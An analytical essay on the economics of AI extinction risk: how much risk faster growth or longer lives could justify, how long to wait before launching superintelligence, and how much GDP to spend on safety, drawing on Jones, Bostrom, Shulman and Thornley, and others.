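If new goods raise the ceiling by 1% a year with or without AI, and leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged, the cut-off under Jones's other assumptions falls from 4.9% to 2.4%. It falls because extinction would destroy a better future that people would have reached even without AI. But if AI speeds up invention so that the ceiling rises by 1.2% a year instead of 1%, the cut-off rises to 22%. At 1.5% a year, it is 51%.

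These rates are only illustrations, and the historical estimates are too fragile to provide measured ones. Even so, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the ceiling's growth changes the cut-off more than going from 10% growth to infinite consumption does in Jones's original model, where the cut-off rises only to 7.1%. Someone who relies on the low cut-offs therefore has to assume that AI will mostly produce more of what people already have.

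New goods also weaken the prediction that richer societies will keep paying more for safety. Trammell points out that some inventions could raise the value of an extra dollar proportionally more than they raise utility. The value of a statistical life (VSL) would then fall, and people would accept more risk for a given gain in income even though their lives had improved.

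## What changes if the same AI also lengthens lives?

The cut-offs so far assume that AI changes how much people consume but not how long they live. An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also help cure cancer and heart disease. Jones adds this possibility to the single-gamble model by assuming that the AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, halves the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%.

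### Why extra years count for so much

Ordinary deaths account for half of the model's 2% discount rate, r. Halving the death rate lowers r to 1.5%, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy any given future year. With γ at 2, total utility without AI is still 325, but with AI it becomes

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458,

so the cut-off is

δ* = 1 − 325/458 = 29%.

Most of the increase comes from the longer lives. If the AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cut-off would still be 26%. Utility has a ceiling, so faster growth can add at most 0.5 to the average year, while an extra year of life adds 6 or more.

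Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. If m is the ordinary yearly death rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T). That chance depends only on the sum of the two rates, so cutting m by half a percentage point offsets an extinction risk of 0.5% a year, however rich or poor the person is.

The value of γ therefore matters much less than before:

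| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

If consumption never changed, halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption raises that by only a few percentage points.

### Patience, births and the 90% figure

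When γ is 2 or 3, a more patient planner is more cautious if lives stay the same length but less cautious if they lengthen. Jones lowers the part of the discount rate that reflects impatience, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. With longer lives, infinite consumption and γ at 2, the cut-off then rises from 30% to 91%.

The total discount rate is now 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant utility of u a year, discounted at rate r, is worth u/r if it lasts for ever, so the future is worth about 11 times as much with AI as without. The planner would therefore accept a 91% chance of losing everything in order to have AI.

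Much of that elevenfold gain goes to people who would not otherwise have existed. Halving the death rate only doubles the average lifespan, but because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, it also makes the population grow faster forever.

Jones gives another example to show that the fixed birth rate isn't essential. In it, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total utility, so a planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. This supports the claim that longer lives can justify very large risks, but not the 91% figure. The population also doubles. If births fell enough to keep the population at its old size, longer lives would add nothing to the planner's total, which counts only how many people are alive at each date and how well they live.

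We can set aside how to value additional people by asking what risk someone already alive should accept for their own sake. In Jones's model, that person should accept a 52% risk if they have no impatience, growth is 10%, γ is 2 and the death rate is halved.

### A test based on life expectancy alone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this approach further. He counts only people now alive and at first ignores consumption. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing.

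If L₀ is a person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and L₁ is what they could expect after a successful launch, launching raises their life expectancy when

risk of death at launch < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly life expectancy at birth worldwide minus the age of the median person. For L₁ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live 1,400 years on average, and the highest acceptable risk would be 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making L₁ 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, that limit would rise to 67%.

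Discounting at 3% a year cuts the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because a life expectancy of 40 years is then worth 18.2 years today and one of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. Even living for ever would be worth only 33.3 years, so raising the 1,400-year figure, which critics have called arbitrary, to a million would barely change the answer.

### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, Bostrom considers launching after a delay. During the delay, safety research lowers the risk from AI while people go on dying of other causes.

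Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), p the current probability that a launch would kill everyone, and s the yearly rate at which research reduces p. Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of s·p. It also exposes each person to a death rate of m₀, but dying before the launch only costs them the long life if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p. Finally, a year of waiting is itself a year lived, worth a fraction m₁ of the long life. The best time to launch is when the gains from waiting a little longer equal the loss:

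s·p + m₁ = m₀·(1 − p),

which gives a threshold of

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

People should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than p*. If they discount future years at a rate ρ, the denominator becomes m₀ + ρ + s, so the threshold is lower and the wait is longer. Starting from a risk of 50%, the results are:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Threshold, no discounting | Threshold, 3% discounting | Wait, no discounting | Wait, 3% discounting |
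|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% | none | never launch |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | none | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

When research is fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to wait longer. When research is very slow, waiting barely lowers the risk, so someone who doesn't discount would launch at once. Someone who discounts might wait decades, because the centuries they could gain are worth much less to them than the years they could lose. The published table of waits without discounting contains one error. It gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, but a reader who re-ran the model got about 31.4 years, and the formula confirms this.

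Discounting has the opposite effect if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer. Suppose that life is ten times as good, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is 9.1 years without discounting but 4.1 years with a 3% discount rate, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

How long a person should want to wait also depends on their age and health. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, and no discounting or change in the quality of life, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

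Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and today's risk is 50%. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists, then at a yearly rate of 70% for a few months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. The best pause between building the system and launching it is then 1.3 years. This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

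### What the life-expectancy test leaves out

Commenters on the internet forum LessWrong challenged several assumptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to counting only people now alive. Without discounting, the formula gives a higher value to a 1-in-30 chance of living 1,400 years than to a certain 40 years. Habryka argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

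Bostrom replied that he considers the view only one part of a more plausible ethical view. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even a modest concern for future people can justify waiting years longer to launch. Another commenter re-ran the model with no discounting and a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. A person who puts this much weight on humanity's survival would reject many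 of the early launches in Bostrom's tables.

People also have wishes that a count of their own years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that this covers only relatives who are already alive. Bostrom conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had put off and might never write.

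Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison, since patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means the result cannot by itself justify imposing the risk on people who would refuse it.

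At a risk of 97%, the average life expectancy after launch is 42 years, but nearly all of that comes from the 3% of cases in which people survive. Bostrom notes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic replied that the formula must then approve of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that appalling, even though some people would survive to have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. His later models allow each additional year to matter less than the one before, which makes the planner more cautious. With 3% discounting, life twice as good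 after launch, and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the best wait before launch from 6.7 years to 8.4.

All of these models also assume that a failed launch simply kills people. Another commenter warned that a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is worse than death, any chance of it lowers the acceptable risk.

If safety research goes as expected, the recommended wait gets shorter each year, so the rule does not postpone the launch for ever, as some critics feared. They argued that if the rule recommends waiting three years today, it will recommend three years again next year, because the people alive then will still have about 40 years left on average. But the risk will also have fallen by then. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait without discounting is 9.4 years. A year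 later, the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years. If research stalled for a year while everyone still expected it to resume, however, the wait would start again at 9.4 years.

Bostrom discusses a more realistic way for delays to repeat. If those in charge are always replaced before they grow old, the decision stays with healthy, middle-aged people, who may always benefit from waiting longer. He thinks competition between developers would normally prevent this, but that it could happen if a single company or an international body controlled the launch.

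Another objection is that ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. In the formula, this lowers m₀ and reduces the loss from waiting. If other advances doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years and the risk fell by 10% a year, the threshold would drop from 19% to 10%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would grow from 9.4 years to 15.3.

Bostrom tests an extreme case in which people can expect to live 1,400 years even before the launch. For a system that already exists and carries an 80% risk, the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. A critic objected that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but said that progress has been slow. Less advanced AI might speed up that progress, which he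 sees as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

### How many years might AI add?

The results depend heavily on how much longer people would live, and forecasters expect much smaller gains than either Jones or Bostrom assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. Using these figures in Bostrom's formula gives

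1 − 85/95 = 10.5%.

In Jones's model, the cut-off for 10% growth with γ at 2 is also about 10.5% if the death rates match life expectancies of 85 and 95 years instead of 100 and 200. It would be 5% if lives did not get longer.

For someone born now who discounts later years at 3%, gaining ten years justifies a risk of only about 2%, because those years come at the end of a long life. People who are now 40 have fewer years to lose, but most will die long before 2100. If a 40-year-old with 45 years left gained two more, the highest acceptable risk would be about 4% without discounting.

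These calculations are only illustrations. The forecasters compared rapid and slow AI progress up to 2030, rather than worlds with and without superintelligence. Life expectancy in 2100 reflects that year's death rates, not the lifespans of people alive today. Many forecasters also expected richer people to gain more years than poorer people.

The same survey gives some idea of how much AI might reduce deaths in poorer countries. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The difference is under 2% of the roughly 62 million deaths worldwide each year. Several forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much soon in places where poverty and weak health systems are the main obstacles.

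Forecasters did not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives either. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whether AI progress was rapid or slow. These forecasts give little support for assuming that life after a successful launch would be twice or ten times as good. However, a superintelligence that ended ageing could change life far more than the forecasters were asked to imagine.

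A median also doesn't reflect unlikely but extreme gains. Suppose rapid progress brings a 10% chance of a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 95 years. The average is then about 225 years, and the highest acceptable risk for a newborn rises from 10.5% to 62%. With discounting at 3%, that risk rises only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

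## How do the sums change when the risk is no longer small?

Under the rule g > δ·v(c), the loss from a risk is proportional to its size, so a 10% chance of death counts exactly 1,000 times as much as a 1 in 10,000 chance. But v(c) is estimated from people's decisions about risks of the smaller size. According to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a typical policy changes a person's risk of dying in a given year by about 1 in 10,000. The risks in the growth models are 100 to 1,000 times larger.

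The VSL is a marginal rate of substitution, so it applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who has accepted a large risk in return for a large gain is richer than before and more likely to die, and would want more money to accept the same additional risk. The reverse holds for someone who has paid a lot for safety, who is now poorer and safer and would pay less for a further reduction in risk.

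### The running example, solved exactly

Take γ at 2 again, so that u(c) = 7 − 1/c and today's utility is 6. A deployment kills the person with probability δ and otherwise raises consumption from 1 to c′ for good. It breaks even when

(1 − δ)·(7 − 1/c′) = 6.

Solving for c′ shows that consumption has to rise by

6δ / (1 − 7δ).

The top of this fraction is the gain required under the marginal rule. For a risk of 1%, the bottom is 0.93, so the person needs a gain of 6.5% instead of 6%. For a risk of 10%, the bottom is 0.3, and the gain needed is 200% instead of 60%. At a risk of one in seven, or 14.3%, the bottom reaches zero, and beyond that point no gain is enough, because a 6-in-7 chance of the highest possible utility, 7, is worth only 6.

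Now suppose the person already faces the risk and can pay to remove it. They will pay until utility with certainty is no better than 6 with probability 1 − δ. The most they would give up is a share of consumption equal to

6δ / (1 + 6δ),

which is 37.5% for a risk of 10%. The same person would therefore demand a gain of 200% to accept a risk that they would give up only 37.5% to escape.

| Risk of death | Marginal rule | Gain needed, log utility | Gain needed, γ = 2 | Gain needed, γ = 3 | Most they would give up, γ = 2 |
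|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% | 23% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | none is enough | 37.5% |
| 20% | 120% | 348% | none is enough | none is enough | 55% |

With γ at 3, no gain in consumption can justify a risk above 7.7%. With log utility there is no such limit, but justifying a 50% risk would require a 400-fold rise in consumption.

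The marginal rule is accurate enough for risks up to about 2%. For a 10% gain, it gives a cut-off of 1.7%, while the exact figure with γ at 2 is 1.5%, so a 1% risk is acceptable under either cut-off and a 2% risk is not. The cut-offs from the growth models need no correction, because those models compare total utilities instead of using a marginal price.

### Why the two amounts part

Most of the gap arises because extra consumption is worth less the more a person already has. Each added dollar of compensation is therefore worth less to the person than the last, while each further dollar they pay is worth more to them, so they stop paying sooner.

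In *How to value a person's life* (2022), the philosopher John Broome gives another reason why the compensation a person requires must rise faster than the risk. Compensation is useful only to someone who lives to spend it, and the greater the risk, the less likely that is. If money is worthless to the dead, no sum can make up for certain death.

In the running example, if every extra dollar were worth as much as the first, only Broome's reason would apply, and a 10% risk would require a gain of 67% instead of 60%. The falling value of consumption accounts for the rest of the rise to 200%. At a 50% risk, Broome's reason alone would double the required gain.

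People would pay more for the same cut in risk when they are already more likely to die. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect, which Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, credits to Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996). In one of Hammitt's examples, a person with $60,000 and a 99% chance of surviving the year would pay $9,210 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 1,000. With a 50% chance of surviving, the same person would pay $16,900.

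Broome goes further than most economists and argues that compensation cannot measure how bad a risk is. A 10% chance of a bad outcome is a tenth as bad as the outcome itself, and a 1% chance is a hundredth as bad, but the compensation people require does not rise in proportion to the risk. In the example, a 10% risk reduces the person's expected utility by ten times as much as a 1% risk does, but requires 31 times the compensation.

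That is a good reason to do the sums in utility and convert to money only at the end, if at all. It doesn't make the 200% figure wrong, because a deployment that offers higher consumption compensates people with something that is worth less to them the more they have, and that they cannot enjoy if they are dead.

Whether to use the 200% or the 37.5% depends on where people start. If they are safe and someone proposes to build a dangerous AI, the relevant figure is the 200%, the gain that would make up for the risk. If the AI is coming anyway and safety work could make it less dangerous, the relevant figure is the 37.5%, which is what they would pay for that reduction in risk. Jones considers the first case in the first of his two papers, where he asks how much risk growth can justify. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the AI's development for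 granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

### When the money has to be found

In the running example, people pay for safety with part of their consumption in every remaining year, but they may not have that long to pay. Hammitt considers a person who has $60,000 to draw on, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% risk of dying this year. The marginal rule implies they would pay $100,000 to remove the risk, which is more than they have. The exact answer depends on how fast their VSL falls as they become poorer. If it falls in proportion to their wealth, they would pay $48,600. If it falls three times as fast (an elasticity of 3, at the top of existing estimates), they would pay $31,100.

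Hammitt finds the first of these amounts, $48,600, implausible. American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year, a third of it on housing, so paying that much would mean giving up nearly everything else. But even with an elasticity of 10, far above any estimate, the person would pay $15,900, over a quarter of what they have.

The same effect appears in the running example. Under the marginal rule, removing a 1% risk is worth 2.4 years' consumption to someone with 40 years left and γ at 2. The person would pay 2.3 years' worth if they could spread the payments over all 40 years, and 1.9 years' worth if they had to pay within ten. If the money had to come out of a single year, they would pay only 0.7 years' worth.

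The correction therefore depends more on the size of the payment than on the size of the risk. Expected utility is proportional to probability, so removing a 10% risk brings exactly ten times the benefit of removing a 1% risk. Suppose a programme removes a 10% risk and costs 1% of consumption. The benefit is 60 times the cost under the marginal rule, and 59 times when calculated exactly with γ at 2. A marginal price gives the wrong answer when someone uses it to find the most that people would pay, or to judge a programme that would cost them a large part of their income.

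### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). If the danger will arrive at some point in the next 20 years, people could pay this in instalments of roughly 5% of GDP a year.

This still roughly holds after the correction. In the running example, spreading the payments over 20 years reduces the amount people would pay by about a tenth, and spreading them over ten years reduces it by about a fifth.

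But $100,000 is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody is selling that. How much they should spend depends on how much safety the money buys. The March 2025 working paper, the fullest account of the model, has a person choose an amount x to spend on safety, and consume the rest of an income y, so as to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V.

V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if the catastrophe does not happen, and β discounts it. The risk falls with spending according to

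δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and the catastrophe happens or fails to happen after ten years. A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The person has a γ of 2 and cares nothing for future generations.

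Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. A simpler calculation that treats everything as linear gives 40%. Diminishing returns to safety spending account for most of the difference and would alone lower the share to about 21%. The rest comes from the correction for large payments, since people who give up a sixth of their income feel the loss of the last dollar more than the first.

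Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

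In a third of the original runs, the best amount was zero. This happens when the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than the consumption it replaces, which Jones approximates as

ξ·T·W < 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 3. If the spending were a fifth as effective, or if only a fifth as much of the risk were removable, the product would be 0.6 and the person should spend nothing.

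### A mismatch of years

These shares are much too high for the risks that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at a VSL of $10 million is worth $33,000. Even removing the full half a percentage point of risk that can be removed would be worth only $50,000.

The model mistakenly mixes two time periods. It bases the fall in risk on ten years of spending but includes only one year's lost consumption in the cost. It then compares that cost with the value of the person's remaining life, estimated at about 120 years' consumption after allowing for the delay. The opening calculation doesn't have this problem because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

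Charging for all ten years has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The published 15.8% is therefore the right answer for an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5% is the right answer for a risk of 5%:

| Initial risk | Best share of GDP, as published | Best share with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
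| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

With the baseline's other assumptions, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. A rough recalculation of the simulations lowers average spending from 8.1% of GDP to about 0.5%, with nothing spent in about five runs out of six. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average falls from 20.7% to about 4%.

An average over runs is also a poor guide to policy, because a government must choose one amount before it knows which run describes the world. The single amount with the highest expected utility is zero when risks are drawn from between 0% and 2%, but positive when they range up to 10%.

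The published chapter's abstract still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones gave the same simulation results in a talk in August 2025, and an average of slightly more than 8% in an interview with Gilson (2026). Jones also told Gilson that even a 1% risk would justify action that is large in economic terms. Under the model's own assumptions about how well safety spending works, this claim holds only for someone who cares about more than their own survival. In one variation, Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one, whose members each value their whole lives twice as much as a 40-year-old values the remaining years. With the years matched up, the best amount to spend on reducing a 1% risk is then about 5% of GDP.

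Someone who accepts the 5% or 10% estimate from the survey of AI researchers doesn't need that addition, because at those risks optimal spending in the selfish version of the model is still 8% to 16% of GDP.

The other way to justify spending at a risk of 1% is to assume that the first dollars achieve far more than the model implies. In the baseline, the first billion dollars buys only about 1.4 times as much safety as the average billion in a full year's GDP. If cheap, effective measures remain unfunded, the early returns could be many times higher. Jones ended the August talk with a much smaller proposal, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Over ten years this costs roughly $3,000 per person, so at a VSL of $10 million it would need to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to break even. Under the baseline formula, the risk would fall by only about 0.01 points.

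### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also argues that AI poses a larger risk than Covid-19's 0.3%, so it should justify giving up at least the 4% of GDP that the pandemic cost. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that the country gave up the right amount.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) concluded in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* that people should be willing to give up 28% of one year's consumption to avoid a death rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid a rate of 0.81%. The risk nearly doubles while the payment rises by less than half, as expected when the money comes out of a single year. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* also adjusts the VSL for large changes in risk, because the risk of death in its simulations could change by nearly 1% in a year.

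The comparison could equally support placing a lower value on safety. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, or 35% of GDP per head, and Americans gave up about a ninth of that. The deaths behind the 0.3% figure happened despite the lost output, so the benefit to weigh against that loss is any further deaths the country avoided. Estimates of that number depend on what people would have done without restrictions.

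Another difference is that Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age. Hammitt adds that people may pay more to avoid risks that are new, dreaded or hard to estimate, which would apply to AI at least as much as to the virus. But the evidence on how much more they would pay is weak.

### A programme with a price tag

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these difficulties by evaluating a particular set of measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% chance of one within a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

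They list measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then runs as follows:

0.1 points × 5/9 = 0.055 points off each American's risk of death

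0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 lives saved on average

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The 5/9 is the minimum share of the world's population that a catastrophe would kill. The $7 million is the lowest VSL that the Department of Transportation used at the time, and 7% is the highest discount rate in US government guidance. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and this alone is more than the cost. The benefits are 20 times the cost with the department's main VSL, a 3% discount rate and a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate.

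They use an ordinary VSL throughout, which is reasonable here because, although the catastrophe would be enormous, the programme changes each person's risk by only about 1 in 1,800 and costs about $1,200 per person over ten years. Even if people had to pay the full cost from one year's income, Hammitt's formula would lower their maximum willingness to pay by only 4% to 12%.

The weak point is the estimate of how much safety the money buys. Shulman and Thornley did not measure the 0.1-point reduction. They ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The baseline formula in Jones's model implies that $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.0045 points, some 20 times less. The two figures concern different dangers, and neither comes from data.

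Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs. At most $10 billion of this is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for measures against pandemics. On their most cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### Giving up seven-eighths of consumption

Growiec and Prettner report the largest figures. They compare a world where safe AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year with one where AI brings the same growth but has a 10% chance of killing everyone at the start. With log utility and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to live in the safe world. They would give up 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.

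These are exact results, known as equivalent variations, so they need no correction for large risks. A marginal price would have put the first one at more than twice everyone's consumption. With log utility, the share of consumption that people keep is

e^(−p·(log C₀ + g/ρ)),

where p is the risk, C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The last two terms are 10.8 and 10, so for a risk of 10% people keep e^(−2.08), or 12.5%.

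Valuing a year of life at the usual six years' consumption greatly changed Growiec and Prettner's limits on acceptable risk, but it hardly changes this result. Lowering the value from 10.8 to 6 reduces the share that people would give up from 87.5% to 80%. With γ at 2 and the same value for a year of life, the share is 88%, close to Growiec and Prettner's statement that people with a γ above 1 would give up almost everything.

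The figure is so high because of growth. Without it, the person with log utility would give up only 45%, and the person with a γ of 2 would give up 37.5%, as in the running example. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, people who lost seven-eighths of their consumption would be as rich as they are now after only seven years, and far richer soon afterwards.

With γ at 2, however, people would spend the first years on less than an eighth of today's consumption, which is below the level at which, under this utility function, life is worse than death. A single person could borrow against future riches to get through those years, but the whole world cannot. The 87.5% is also what people would give up for guaranteed safety, so it doesn't show how much a government should spend on research that might fail. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless use it to argue that the world spends far too little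 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020.

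## Can years of life and separate hazards be valued one at a time?

Most of the calculations so far value each year of life on its own and then add up the years. They also treat AI as if it were the only large danger people face. Both approaches assume separability, meaning that parts of an outcome can be valued one at a time, and both can change how much risk looks acceptable.

### A sure 40 years, or an even chance of 80

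Suppose a person who is certain to live 40 more years can trade this for a coin toss between dying now and living 80 more. If lifetime utility is the number of years times u(c), the two options are equally good, because both average 40 years. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, showed that the standard model of lifetime choices assumes this indifference to risk in the length of life. Economists would think it odd to assume the same about money, since most people prefer a sure $40,000 to an even chance of $80,000 or nothing.

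Discounting hides the problem. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the sure 40 years are worth 23 years today and the coin toss only 15, so the person refuses the toss. But they refuse because they are impatient, and the same impatience makes them care less about consumption in old age. The standard model cannot describe someone who saves carefully for retirement and still hates to gamble with their life.

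Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, separate the two attitudes. In the simplest version of their model, lifetime utility is

U = (1 − e^(−k·S)) / k,

where S is the sum of the yearly utilities and k is a positive constant. When k is close to zero, U is just the sum. When k is larger, each extra year adds less than the one before. If every year has the same utility u, the value of an additional year falls at a rate of k·u per year of life.

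Jones accepts a risk of up to 50% in return for doubling everyone's lifespan. For a person with 40 years left, the new formula turns that cut-off into

δ* = 1 / (1 + e^(40·k·u)).

| Rate k·u | Sure years as good as an even chance of 0 or 80 | Cut-off for doubling 40 years to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50% |
| 1% | 32 | 40% |
| 3% | 20 | 23% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 12% |
| 10% | 7 | 1.8% |

Longer lives for the survivors raise the cut-off less than one might expect. If they lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example, the cut-off would be 30% in the 3% row and only 1.8% in the last row. Bostrom finds that large risks often remain acceptable when each extra year is worth less than the one before, but this depends on how quickly the value falls.

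### How averse are people to this risk?

Bommier and Villeneuve estimate k·u from how the VSL changes with age. In the additive model without discounting, a person with 40 years left would pay four times as much to avoid the same small risk as a person with ten years left, if both consume the same amount. With k·u at 3%, they would pay 6.6 times as much. A steep fall in the VSL at older ages is therefore evidence of aversion to lifespan risk.

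The wage data they use, from a study by Aldy and Viscusi, do show a steep fall. If people discount consumption by at least 3% a year, the additive model explains at most 58% of the variation with age. The new formula explains 89% to 96% with the same number of adjustable parameters. The additive model can fit as well only if people value consumption more the later it comes, by an implausible 8.1% a year.

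The estimates of k·u are between 8% and 12%, close to the last row of the table. That seems too high, because a person in that row would rather have eight certain years than an even chance of 80. Bommier and Villeneuve also acknowledge that their estimates depend on this set of wage results and that other studies find a slower decline with age. A rate of 1% to 5% looks easier to defend, and it still lowers the cut-off from 50% to between 40% and 12%.

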